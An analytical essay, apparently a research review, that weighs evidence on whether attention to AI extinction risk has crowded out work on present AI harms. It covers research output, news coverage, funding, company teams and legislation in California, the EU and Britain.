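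Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share problems such as opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Researchers in the two fields often use the same tool for different purposes. Ethics researchers study explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers study them to prevent the failure. Involving the people affected by a system in its design is common in ethics papers but almost absent from safety papers.

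One study used a program to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists for safety and ethics papers were. The similarity grew over the years, mainly because safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper, while ethics papers did not move towards safety in the same way.

This trend fits both a genuine broadening of safety research and the idea that safety has drawn ethics researchers into its agenda. Ethics researchers who switched fields would publish safety papers, and if they kept their old interests, those papers would make safety look more like ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. Both fields also turned to language models in these years, which would give them a shared vocabulary even if their concerns had not changed.

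### Safety's share of AI papers

Safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences. They found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking that of ethics. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers three large machine-learning conferences and reports an increase from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though one of the three had not yet taken place that year.

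Earlier counts that covered a wider range of publications found smaller shares. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) put safety at less than 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* explains that the Georgetown team used a broad definition, not limited to existential risk, so the share devoted to catastrophe must have been smaller still. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially big jump in safety research in 2023. These percentages are not comparable with one another because, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, there is no accepted standard for what belongs to the field.

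Research on catastrophe also does not account for most of the growth. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the Forum post, 657 are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 about alignment training. Only 55 are about dangerous-capability evaluation, 34 about scheming and deception, and 3 about biological risk. Some of the growth may come from authors who now describe work on robustness or interpretability as safety research because the term has become fashionable.

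Conference counts leave out preprints, reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears. This makes the field look smaller than it is, but it could also exaggerate its growth. If researchers who used to post on LessWrong began submitting to conferences, the count would rise without any additional research. Many ethics researchers publish in law, philosophy or social science journals, which conference counts also leave out.

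Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overshadowed ethics, especially research on harm to Black people. They report that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race, and that 11% mention direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The way they classified papers partly explains these differences. They assigned each paper to only one class and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, including discrimination. A paper about a model's racism would normally count as ethics, even if its writers thought it was relevant to safety.

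### Ethics papers against their earlier trend

A share can shrink without the number of papers falling. Silva and Oduro list how many papers each conference accepted, so we can test this roughly with AIES and FAccT. The projections below extend the growth from 2020 to 2022, first by the same number of papers each year and then by the same percentage.

| Year | Papers at AIES and FAccT | Same yearly number added | Same percentage growth |
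|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 138 | – | – |
| 2021 | 183 | – | – |
| 2022 | 279 | – | – |
| 2023 | 241 | 350 | 397 |
| 2024 | 317 | 420 | 564 |
| 2025 | 444 | 491 | 802 |

Output at these conferences more than tripled in five years, even as safety research grew. But it was below both projections in every year after 2022, which is the pattern crowding out would produce. In 2025 the shortfall was 47 papers under one projection and 358 under the other.

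It is weak evidence, though, because three years are too few to establish a trend. Most of the early growth came from a single jump in 2022, when FAccT went from 74 papers to 174. Extending a straight line through 2020 and 2021 alone would give only 363 papers in 2025, and the actual figure of 444 would then be above the trend. The dip in 2023 also came too early to be caused by that year's publicity about extinction, since researchers had done most of the work before the pause letter appeared in March. AIES and FAccT accounted for 2.0% of all papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and 2.2% in 2025.

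Displacement might be easier to find at the large technical conferences, where safety and ethics papers compete for the same reviewers. Silva and Oduro predicted that research focused on race would not rise there alongside safety research, and report that it did not. That is consistent with crowding out, but also with a lack of interest that predated the growth of safety research. The number of accepted papers grew enormously while the acceptance rate stayed between 20% and 30%, according to the Forum post, so a safety paper did not have to take an ethics paper's place.

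The other yearly figures don't separate the two fields. Roytburg and Miller's combined total rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. It dropped to 1,275 in 2025, but only because they did not yet have that year's papers from two of the largest conferences. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports that leading conferences accepted 1,278 papers on responsible AI in 2024, up from 992 the year before, continuing a steady rise since 2019. That category covers safety as well as fairness, so growth in one could hide a decline in the other. The Forum post's classifier has a separate class for ethics and fairness, and its data are public, so someone could plot the two fields side by side at the same conferences.

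### Researchers who change fields

No published study appears to follow individual authors between safety and ethics. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses a method that such a study could adopt. It compares the topics each author wrote about in successive periods and scores the difference, with zero meaning no change. In five computing subfields, including computer vision and information systems, the typical score was between 0.25 and 0.30, so most authors kept to similar subjects. There were still noticeable flows, such as a net movement from computer vision into general AI research. Ethics researchers may be less settled, but if they are equally so, few of them will have left for safety.

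The Forum post gives indirect evidence of where safety's new authors came from. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 in 2026 whose full text was available. Most of the growth therefore came from outside the established safety community. General machine learning is the most likely source because it is so large. On Silva and Oduro's figures, at least 87% of the papers in 2025 were about neither safety nor ethics. Ethics researchers might still be more likely to switch to safety than specialists in image compression, because they are already interested in how AI affects people.

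Following established authors would also miss newcomers' choice of field, which may be the main form of competition. A student who chooses safety over ethics for a first project hasn't changed fields, so comparing earlier and later papers won't reveal the choice. Roytburg and Miller's network also leaves out most newcomers, because it excludes the 78% of authors with only one paper in their collection. To find out what newcomers would otherwise have studied, researchers would have to ask them, or compare students who received a safety fellowship with similar applicants who narrowly missed one.

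## News coverage, funding and staffing over time

Late in 2023, Erich Grunewald complained that people kept asserting or denying that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, though nobody seemed to have looked at the evidence. He examined whether interest in present harms had fallen after the events of that spring. In about ten weeks, the pause letter appeared, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a halt to AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and leading researchers and executives signed the extinction statement. Grunewald worked in AI governance and disclosed that he stood closer to the safety camp than to its critics.

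### Grunewald's test

Grunewald used five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. In the environmental comparison, air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and that share has fallen over three decades in which climate change came to dominate environmental politics. Grunewald admitted that climate change could still have been a distraction. Without that distraction, the share might have fallen faster. The other four kinds of evidence have the same limitation.

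Prominent ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster from the spring of 2023 onward. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender each had a sudden jump. But all three had publicly disputed the extinction warnings, so some people may have followed them because of that dispute rather than for their work on present harms.

The searches are more informative because Grunewald tried to estimate what would have happened otherwise. He assumed that general interest in AI drives searches for both existential risk and present harms. Holding that interest constant, he estimated how searches for each topic changed when searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies). The table shows some of those estimates beside the simple change from the months before the wave to the months after it, also in standard deviations.

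| Search topic | Change after the wave | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 |

Searches for copyright rose the most in the before-and-after comparison, but Grunewald's model implies that they would have risen further without interest in existential risk. A before-and-after comparison cannot detect this effect. It can also suggest crowding out where the model shows no sign of it, as with autonomous weapons, for which searches fell.

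A weakness of the model is its assumption that no hidden cause affected searches for both subjects. A Senate hearing on both copyright and catastrophe, for example, could increase searches for both and conceal any displacement. Grunewald called this evidence weak, and for most topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis with later data. Trippenbach and colleagues collected search figures up to 2025, but they used different terms and no such model.

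### What AI news covers

Critics who say extinction dominates the news can cite *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins, 2023). Roe and Perkins collected 671 British headlines about AI from January through May 2023 and sorted them into themes they developed from reading them. The largest theme, "impending danger", accounted for 248 headlines (37%). Another 77 (11%) described AI's "negative capabilities", such as a chatbot's false claim that a mayor had gone to prison for bribery.

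"Impending danger" includes a headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk as well as one about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Roe and Perkins do not report how many of the 248 were about extinction, so we can't conclude that there were three stories about catastrophe for every one about a present harm. Their collection also stopped on 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out, so it missed nearly all the coverage of that statement.

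The number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found an even steeper rise in 5,846 English-language articles from the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch. Attention to AI grew tenfold in the six months after the launch, and articles linked AI more closely with danger. Because coverage grew so much, stories about extinction did not have to displace other stories about AI. Present harms could get a smaller share of AI news but more articles than before, and the subjects that lost space might have had nothing to do with AI.

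Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the largest count of news articles by type of AI risk, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o to pick out 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that reported a negative effect of AI. They then used the model to sort the effects into categories, and an article could fall into several.

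| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Invasion of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

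The societal category includes predictions, such as a financial system too complicated for anyone to control, so it does not measure present harms alone. Narrower categories make a fairer comparison. Privacy appeared in 13.6% of articles and discrimination in 13.0%, each nearly twice the figure for existential risk.

Allaham and his colleagues checked GPT-4o's coding against 1,060 examples they had classified themselves and found that it put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant examples. Errors of this size would not reverse the order. Even if the model caught only 70% of the existential articles and wrongly included none, the true share would be about 10%. A bigger problem is that the team could not retrieve most articles, often because of paywalls, so the results may not hold for newspapers that charge their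 readers.

A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), classified 12,385 articles from six countries with a different scheme. About 20% of the American articles fell under failures and limitations of AI systems. This category combines extinction with complaints that a chatbot's safeguards are easy to break, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean more attention to catastrophe. Right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction under this heading, and left-leaning outlets about unreliable systems.

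The discrimination figures have a similar problem. Discrimination appeared in 36.1% of the right-leaning outlets' articles and 24.9% of the left-leaning outlets' articles. The right-leaning outlets complained about things like Google's image generator portraying America's founders as people of colour, while the left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and on police arresting a pregnant woman after a false facial-recognition match. A critic who wants more coverage of algorithmic discrimination would probably count only some of these stories.

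*Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, similarly finds that their coverage emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. Some of the gloom in the news may have little to do with the safety movement. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American stories about AI are more cautionary than those elsewhere, but that North American news is also more negative in general.

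These studies make it hard to argue that extinction dominated AI news as a whole. They are much weaker evidence on whether it crowded out other topics, because the two large counts pool nearly three years of articles. If extinction displaced everything else for a few weeks in 2023, the average would not show it. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) tracks several present harms over time in public discussion of language models in health. Mentions of damage to the information people rely on rose steadily, and mentions of poor accountability also rose, though the patterns on TikTok and Reddit sometimes differed. However, health is a small part of AI news, and extinction is unlikely to compete with present harms for attention there.

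No published content analysis covers September 2026, so we don't know whether coverage of present harms fell that month, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-monitoring company CARMA, analysed 6,006 articles from 45 markets, but its sample ends in June. A good test would count weekly stories about harms such as sexual deepfakes and biased hiring software in the same outlets before and after the resignation. It would also have to account for other news, because coverage of these harms could have fallen if reporters turned instead to the AI agents that had hacked other organisations' systems.

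### Where the money comes from

Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics organisations. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the wave of extinction warnings, Ford gave it another $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly rate from about $114,000 to $443,000. That month Ford also gave a new $1.1 million grant to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. Grunewald listed no renewal of MacArthur's two-year, $1 million grant to DAIR from 2021, though one may have come later. He acknowledged that foundations can take months to decide on grants, so late 2023 was early to look for a change.

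Safety funding has grown greatly since then. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, before Coxon resigned. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the researcher who put the chance of extinction at about 50%.

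The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists other donors, but its figures are often guesses. The table combines some of these figures with Coefficient Giving's own numbers and the largest recent pledge for public-interest work on AI.

| Funder | What the figure covers | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and field-building | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
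| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety grants it makes or recommends | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | "AI resilience", including effects on young people | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly existential risk from AI | $35 million | $30 million |
| Humanity AI | Democracy, education, culture, work and security | Launched in October | $100 million, if spread evenly |

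Nine funders on the *Bulletin*'s list have figures for both years. Their figures total about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder passes money through another. The 2026 total is uncertain, since the compiler doubled the increase that Longview's website showed for the first half of the year.

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* says the coalition will spend the $500 million over five years and lists concerns such as workers losing their jobs, the theft of artists' work, and automated decisions about credit. Some of the money will therefore pay for work on present harms and some for broader projects, such as using AI well in schools. The pledge is larger than that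 of the coalition's predecessor in November 2023, when ten philanthropies promised over $200 million without giving a timetable. Grants have started on a smaller scale, with MacArthur announcing a first $10 million of its own and Partnership on AI receiving $500,000.

By these figures, Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about ten times as much to AI safety in 2026 as Humanity AI would spend in an average year. Its lead has widened, so the share of funding going to public-interest work has probably fallen. The amount that work receives appears to have risen, though a pledge can include grants that a foundation would have made anyway. Nobody has published a total for present harms that also counts universities, governments and smaller donors.

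There is no evidence that a major funder moved money from one cause to the other. None of the ten foundations in Humanity AI is among the safety funders in the *Bulletin*, so the two sums come largely from different donors. Coefficient Giving's other programmes have also grown. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. If the total was $1 billion and the increase exactly 50%, the 2024 total was about $670 million. Subtracting AI safety funding leaves roughly $500 million for everything else in 2024 and $650 million in 2025, so the rest of the budget grew by nearly a third even as the AI share rose from about 25% to 35%.

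That budget could have grown faster without AI. But much of the rest goes to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, so if AI safety displaced anything there, it was more likely malaria prevention than audits of hiring software. That would be a serious loss to anyone who shares Thorstad's doubts about the case for AI catastrophe, but it isn't the loss most AI ethics critics have in mind.

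The OpenAI Foundation is a better place to look for competition between catastrophic risks and present harms, because it funds work on both from one budget. According to the *Bulletin*, it plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across life sciences, the economic effects of AI, AI resilience and support for communities. AI resilience alone covers biosecurity and model safety as well as AI's effects on young people. If the foundation's board became more worried about catastrophe, it could shift money between these programmes without changing the total. The foundation gave nothing for AI resilience in 2025, so there is no trend to examine yet.

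Coefficient Giving says that staff time, rather than money, is now the main limit on its impact, and it encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. If safety funding does hurt work on present harms, it probably does so by drawing researchers away with better pay. An ethics organisation can keep all its grants and still lose a good researcher to an alignment laboratory that pays more.

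### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while people working on policy, advocacy and related subjects rose from 100 to 500. The analyst found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety.

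The list has obvious flaws. It includes Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 staff. One commenter argued that it leaves out many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, and the analyst agreed. Another, from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged in the count. The non-technical list also includes 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both of which Grunewald had counted as ethics organisations. Some of the apparent growth in safety staffing therefore comes from counting people who work on present harms.

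No comparable estimate exists for AI ethics. The number of papers at its two main conferences more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, so its workforce is unlikely to have collapsed, but paper counts are a poor measure of how many people have secure jobs. Job losses are easiest to see among ethics researchers at companies.

### The teams that companies closed

In November 2022, days after buying Twitter, Elon Musk dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team. In March 2023, news broke that Microsoft had eliminated a team that helped product designers apply its principles for responsible AI, though it kept a separate office that set the rules. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which focused on catastrophic risk rather than present harms, after both of the team's leaders resigned. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023 to work on controlling systems much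 smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

The timing of the cuts to ethics teams does not fit well with the idea that fear of catastrophe caused them. If it had, the companies should have been moving resources into long-term safety at the time. Musk made his cuts before ChatGPT came out, and Microsoft's were reported shortly before the pause letter. A critic could reply that Musk was already known for warning about AI and signed that letter four months after closing Twitter's ethics team. But he was cutting about half of the company's workforce, and Twitter had no long-term safety team to receive the savings.

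Commercial pressure explains all three closures more simply. Twitter needed to save money, Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs while rushing to add language models to its products, and OpenAI was competing to release better models. Neither ethics nor long-term safety work brings in revenue quickly, and both can delay a product. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) calls AI companies' spending on safety staff a "rounding error" compared with their spending on making models more powerful. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and planned to grow from about 4,500 to 8,000 employees, mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales.

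Three well-known closures are a small and selective sample, since a company that quietly enlarges a team rarely makes the news. Commercial pressure also does not rule out competition between the remaining teams. A company with a fixed number of posts for preventing harm must divide them between bias testers and alignment researchers, and pressure to keep that number low would make the choice harder. Outsiders could examine this if companies published yearly staff numbers for each kind of work. Those figures would need careful interpretation, because Coefficient Giving is now encouraging staff at the leading AI companies to start their own organisations, and an alignment researcher who leaves a company may still be working on the same problem.

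## What governments have legislated and tested

Laws and official agendas show which harms won political attention. The table lists the main measures since 2023.

| Measure | Date | Harm addressed | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Both kinds | Yes, mainly on federal agencies | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Mainly risks from the most capable models | No | Later summits changed the emphasis |
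| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Both kinds | Yes | Applies in stages |
| California's deepfake laws | September 2024 | Sexual and election deepfakes | Yes | A federal judge struck down two of the election laws |
| California's SB 1047 | September 2024 | Catastrophic risk | Would have been | Newsom vetoed it |
| Take It Down Act (US) | May 2025 | Intimate images, real or AI-made, published without consent | Yes | In force |
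| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Yes | In force |
| California's first "No Robo Bosses" bill | 2025 | Automated decisions at work | Would have been | Newsom vetoed it |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Yes | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU Omnibus | July 2026 | Delays "high-risk" duties; bans AI-made intimate imagery | Yes | In force, with later starting dates |
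| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 2026 | Any, through independent audits | Yes | Enacted |
| California's SB 947 | September 2026 | Automated firing and discipline | Yes | Takes effect July 2027 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Risks from the most powerful AI | No | Companies police themselves |

The Take It Down Act, the only act of Congress in the table, addresses a present harm. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. Congress has imposed no comparable duties on developers to prevent catastrophes.

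### California's vetoes and second attempts

California offers the best comparison because the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on both kinds of bill three years in a row. In 2024 he signed the deepfake laws and vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

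In 2025 he did the opposite, signing SB 53 and vetoing the first "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have regulated employers' use of automated decisions. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 53 requires some developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Someone looking only at 2025 would conclude that the government protected the public from catastrophe but did not protect workers from their employers' software.

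A year later, Newsom signed a second version, SB 947. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), an employer may not fire or discipline someone based primarily on a system's output unless a person corroborates the decision, for example with personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output misleading, the employer can't use it. The employee must receive written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

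The vetoed predecessor to SB 947 would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, protected contractors as well as employees, and usually required notice before an employer used such a system. The narrower SB 947 does nothing for people whom hiring software rejects. SB 53 was also a milder successor to a vetoed bill, because it relies mainly on disclosure. In both cases, a narrower law followed the year after the veto, which suggests that the burden on business mattered more to Newsom than whether the harm was present or catastrophic. The business group CalChamber led the opposition to SB 947 and complained of overly broad definitions, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

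September 2026 was also a small test of whether news about extinction keeps governments from acting on other matters. Legislators had passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August, before Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines, so the publicity could have affected only what Newsom signed. He still approved many measures on present harms that month, including one that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, he signed 13 bills on 30 September alone, including one that stops hospitals from letting AI replace a clinician's judgement and another that bars education companies from training AI on students' data. *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits* (Berg, 2026) also reports stronger safeguards against deepfakes.

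Other laws from that session require employers to disclose when automation causes a mass layoff, and ban AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions. The month's main measures on the safety of AI models, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent audits and a public register of auditors. They cover compliance with state law generally, so the same auditor might examine both a frontier developer and a company's personnel software. Although the two kinds of audit share a framework, they need different expertise, so auditors could still be in short supply.

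Other states, including Illinois with SB 315, have taken up measures aimed at the developers of the strongest models. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The spread of such laws shows that catastrophic risk has become an ordinary subject for state legislators. California's record gives no sign that they had to stop addressing present harms to take it up.

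### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union looks worse for present harms. Its AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Providers must check their data, manage risks and make human oversight possible. A separate part covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

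The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit were due to begin that month, but the Omnibus, a law amending the act, moved them to December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules that cover catastrophe therefore took effect on time, while people rejected by biased hiring software must wait another 16 months for the act's main protection, as would be expected if the focus on catastrophe crowded out present harms.

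When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that many member states had been slow to appoint authorities. It did not cite concern about catastrophe as a reason. Its original proposal tied the starting date to the arrival of the standards, with the new dates as a backstop.

Industry pressure probably helps explain why the Commission responded to the missing standards with a long delay, when it could have kept the original date and published interim guidance. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then four months later proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The executives had also wanted a pause for general-purpose models, but did not get one because the Commission had by then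 finished a code of practice for those models, while the high-risk standards were still in draft.

The focus on catastrophe could also have caused the delay less directly, since officials who spent 2025 on the code for general-purpose models could not spend that time preparing for the high-risk rules. However, the standards came from separate European standards bodies, whose committees had their own members and disagreements. To establish the link, someone would have to show that the Commission took staff or money away from the high-risk work, and the official explanation for the delay includes no evidence of that.

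The Omnibus also treated present harms differently from one another. Its new bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material start in December 2026, a year before the postponed duties. The original act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools had already taken effect, and National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026) describes it as a precedent for California's ban. A flat ban needs fewer technical standards than a duty to test hiring software for bias, and few companies will publicly defend the product it forbids.

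### From Bletchley to Paris

The strongest case that discussion of catastrophe took time from present harms comes from the international summits, where ministers have only two days. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 held four round tables about risk on its first day. Three covered misuse of the most capable models, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered bias, elections, crime and inequality together.

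Critics objected at the time. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked in a speech in London that day whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. On the summit's second day, Kak, of the AI Now Institute, asked delegates whose safety they meant, and what would happen to systems already on the market with known effects on jobs and privacy. She also wanted enforceable consequences when an evaluation found harm. The organisers did not shut critics out, since they invited Kak, but one speech could not change the agenda.

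It is harder to say what ministers would otherwise have done with those two days. Rishi Sunak's government called the summit because it was worried about the most capable models, and without that worry there might have been no AI summit. The final declaration mentioned fairness, privacy and bias. The UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), which the summit commissioned, covered bias, jobs and the environment as well as loss of control. The summit gave present harms a small share of its time, but it also drew some attention to them that they might not otherwise have received.

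Later summits provide a rough test of whether the focus on catastrophe was keeping present harms off the agenda. If it was, present harms should have received more attention as that focus faded. The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to safety. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave more time to jobs, culture and the environment, but attention to investment and other commercial opportunities grew more than attention to present harms. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

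### The visibility gap

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, by Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), is the best-known attempt to quantify this complaint. They argue that initiatives such as the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI concentrated on speculative catastrophes while researchers were documenting other harms, a difference they call a "visibility gap".

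A literature review collected papers on the risks of foundation models, the large models that serve as a base for many products. It found 64 by following citations from a handful of core papers and 114 by searching five databases, which left 167 after duplicates were removed. It sorted these into 14 categories, and a paper could appear in more than one. Bias appeared in 71 papers (42.5%), misinformation in 45 and cybersecurity in 37. Only two papers (1.2%) dealt with extreme or catastrophic risk.

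Domínguez Hernández and colleagues coded academic papers but no declarations, laws or summit agendas, so they have no percentage for policy to compare with the 1.2%. They base their claim about governments on their reading of prominent initiatives. They acknowledge that they did not analyse non-academic sources and that someone should do so.

The research sample is also skewed toward present harms. The core papers included "Stochastic Parrots", and following citations from it will mostly lead to other work on present harms. The database search ended in July 2023 and left out reports and opinion pieces. A paper on AI-assisted hacking counts as cybersecurity even if its writers had a catastrophe in mind. A wider search would probably have found more than two papers on catastrophic risk, although it would be surprising if it had found as many as 71.

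Even a perfect measure of the gap in paper counts would not settle how governments should divide their time. In 2023 researchers could easily study a model that produced biased text, but they had no model capable of causing a catastrophe. The number of papers therefore depends on what researchers can observe as well as what is important. A minister could even argue that a danger with two papers needs a summit more than a danger with 71. The better criticism is that governments had a lot of evidence about bias and did little with it, which would be a failure whatever they did about catastrophe.

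A later study, *Regulating AI* (2026), examined reports on AI policy from American states and found that they tended to frame risks in narrow technical terms. The reports overlooked the poorly paid workers abroad who label training data. They praised AI's potential to help with climate change but scarcely mentioned the energy it uses. This supports the complaint that officials neglect social harms. But enthusiasm for the technology and a habit of treating risk as an engineering problem would explain these omissions even if concern about extinction played no part.

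### Britain's Lords and its institute

In February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It called concerns about existential risk exaggerated and warned that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

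Critics of the safety movement can quote this, but the committee's priorities only partly matched theirs. It asked for better protection against discrimination and faster action on cybercrime, disinformation and child abuse material, but its main worry was that Britain would miss the commercial benefits of language models and depend on foreign companies. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reported the findings as a warning about missing an AI gold rush.

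The committee also distinguished existential from catastrophic risk. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage, and thought one unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. It described the lack of agreed warning signs as a blind spot needing immediate attention. It wanted mandatory tests for high-risk models because it thought relying on companies' promises would be "naïve". A government that followed all this advice would have talked less about extinction and regulated catastrophic risk more strictly.

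In April, technology secretary Donelan (2024) replied that the government was already balancing safety with innovation, and that its AI Safety Institute worked with ethicists and researchers on social effects. She accepted that binding rules for the most powerful models might become necessary but refused to rush into legislation. A month later, she added that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. Its tests could inform ministers, but it had no power to keep a model off the market.

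According to Donelan's reply, the government had put £100 million into the institute and committed £1.5 billion to computing infrastructure during 2023. These figures suggest that the computing budget was a more obvious source of extra money for work on discrimination than the safety budget. UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* records that the committee's main complaints in response to Donelan were about copyright and market competition.

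In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the UK's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This is the clearest case in the record of a public body explicitly dropping a present harm while continuing to work on severe risks. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the change worried him.

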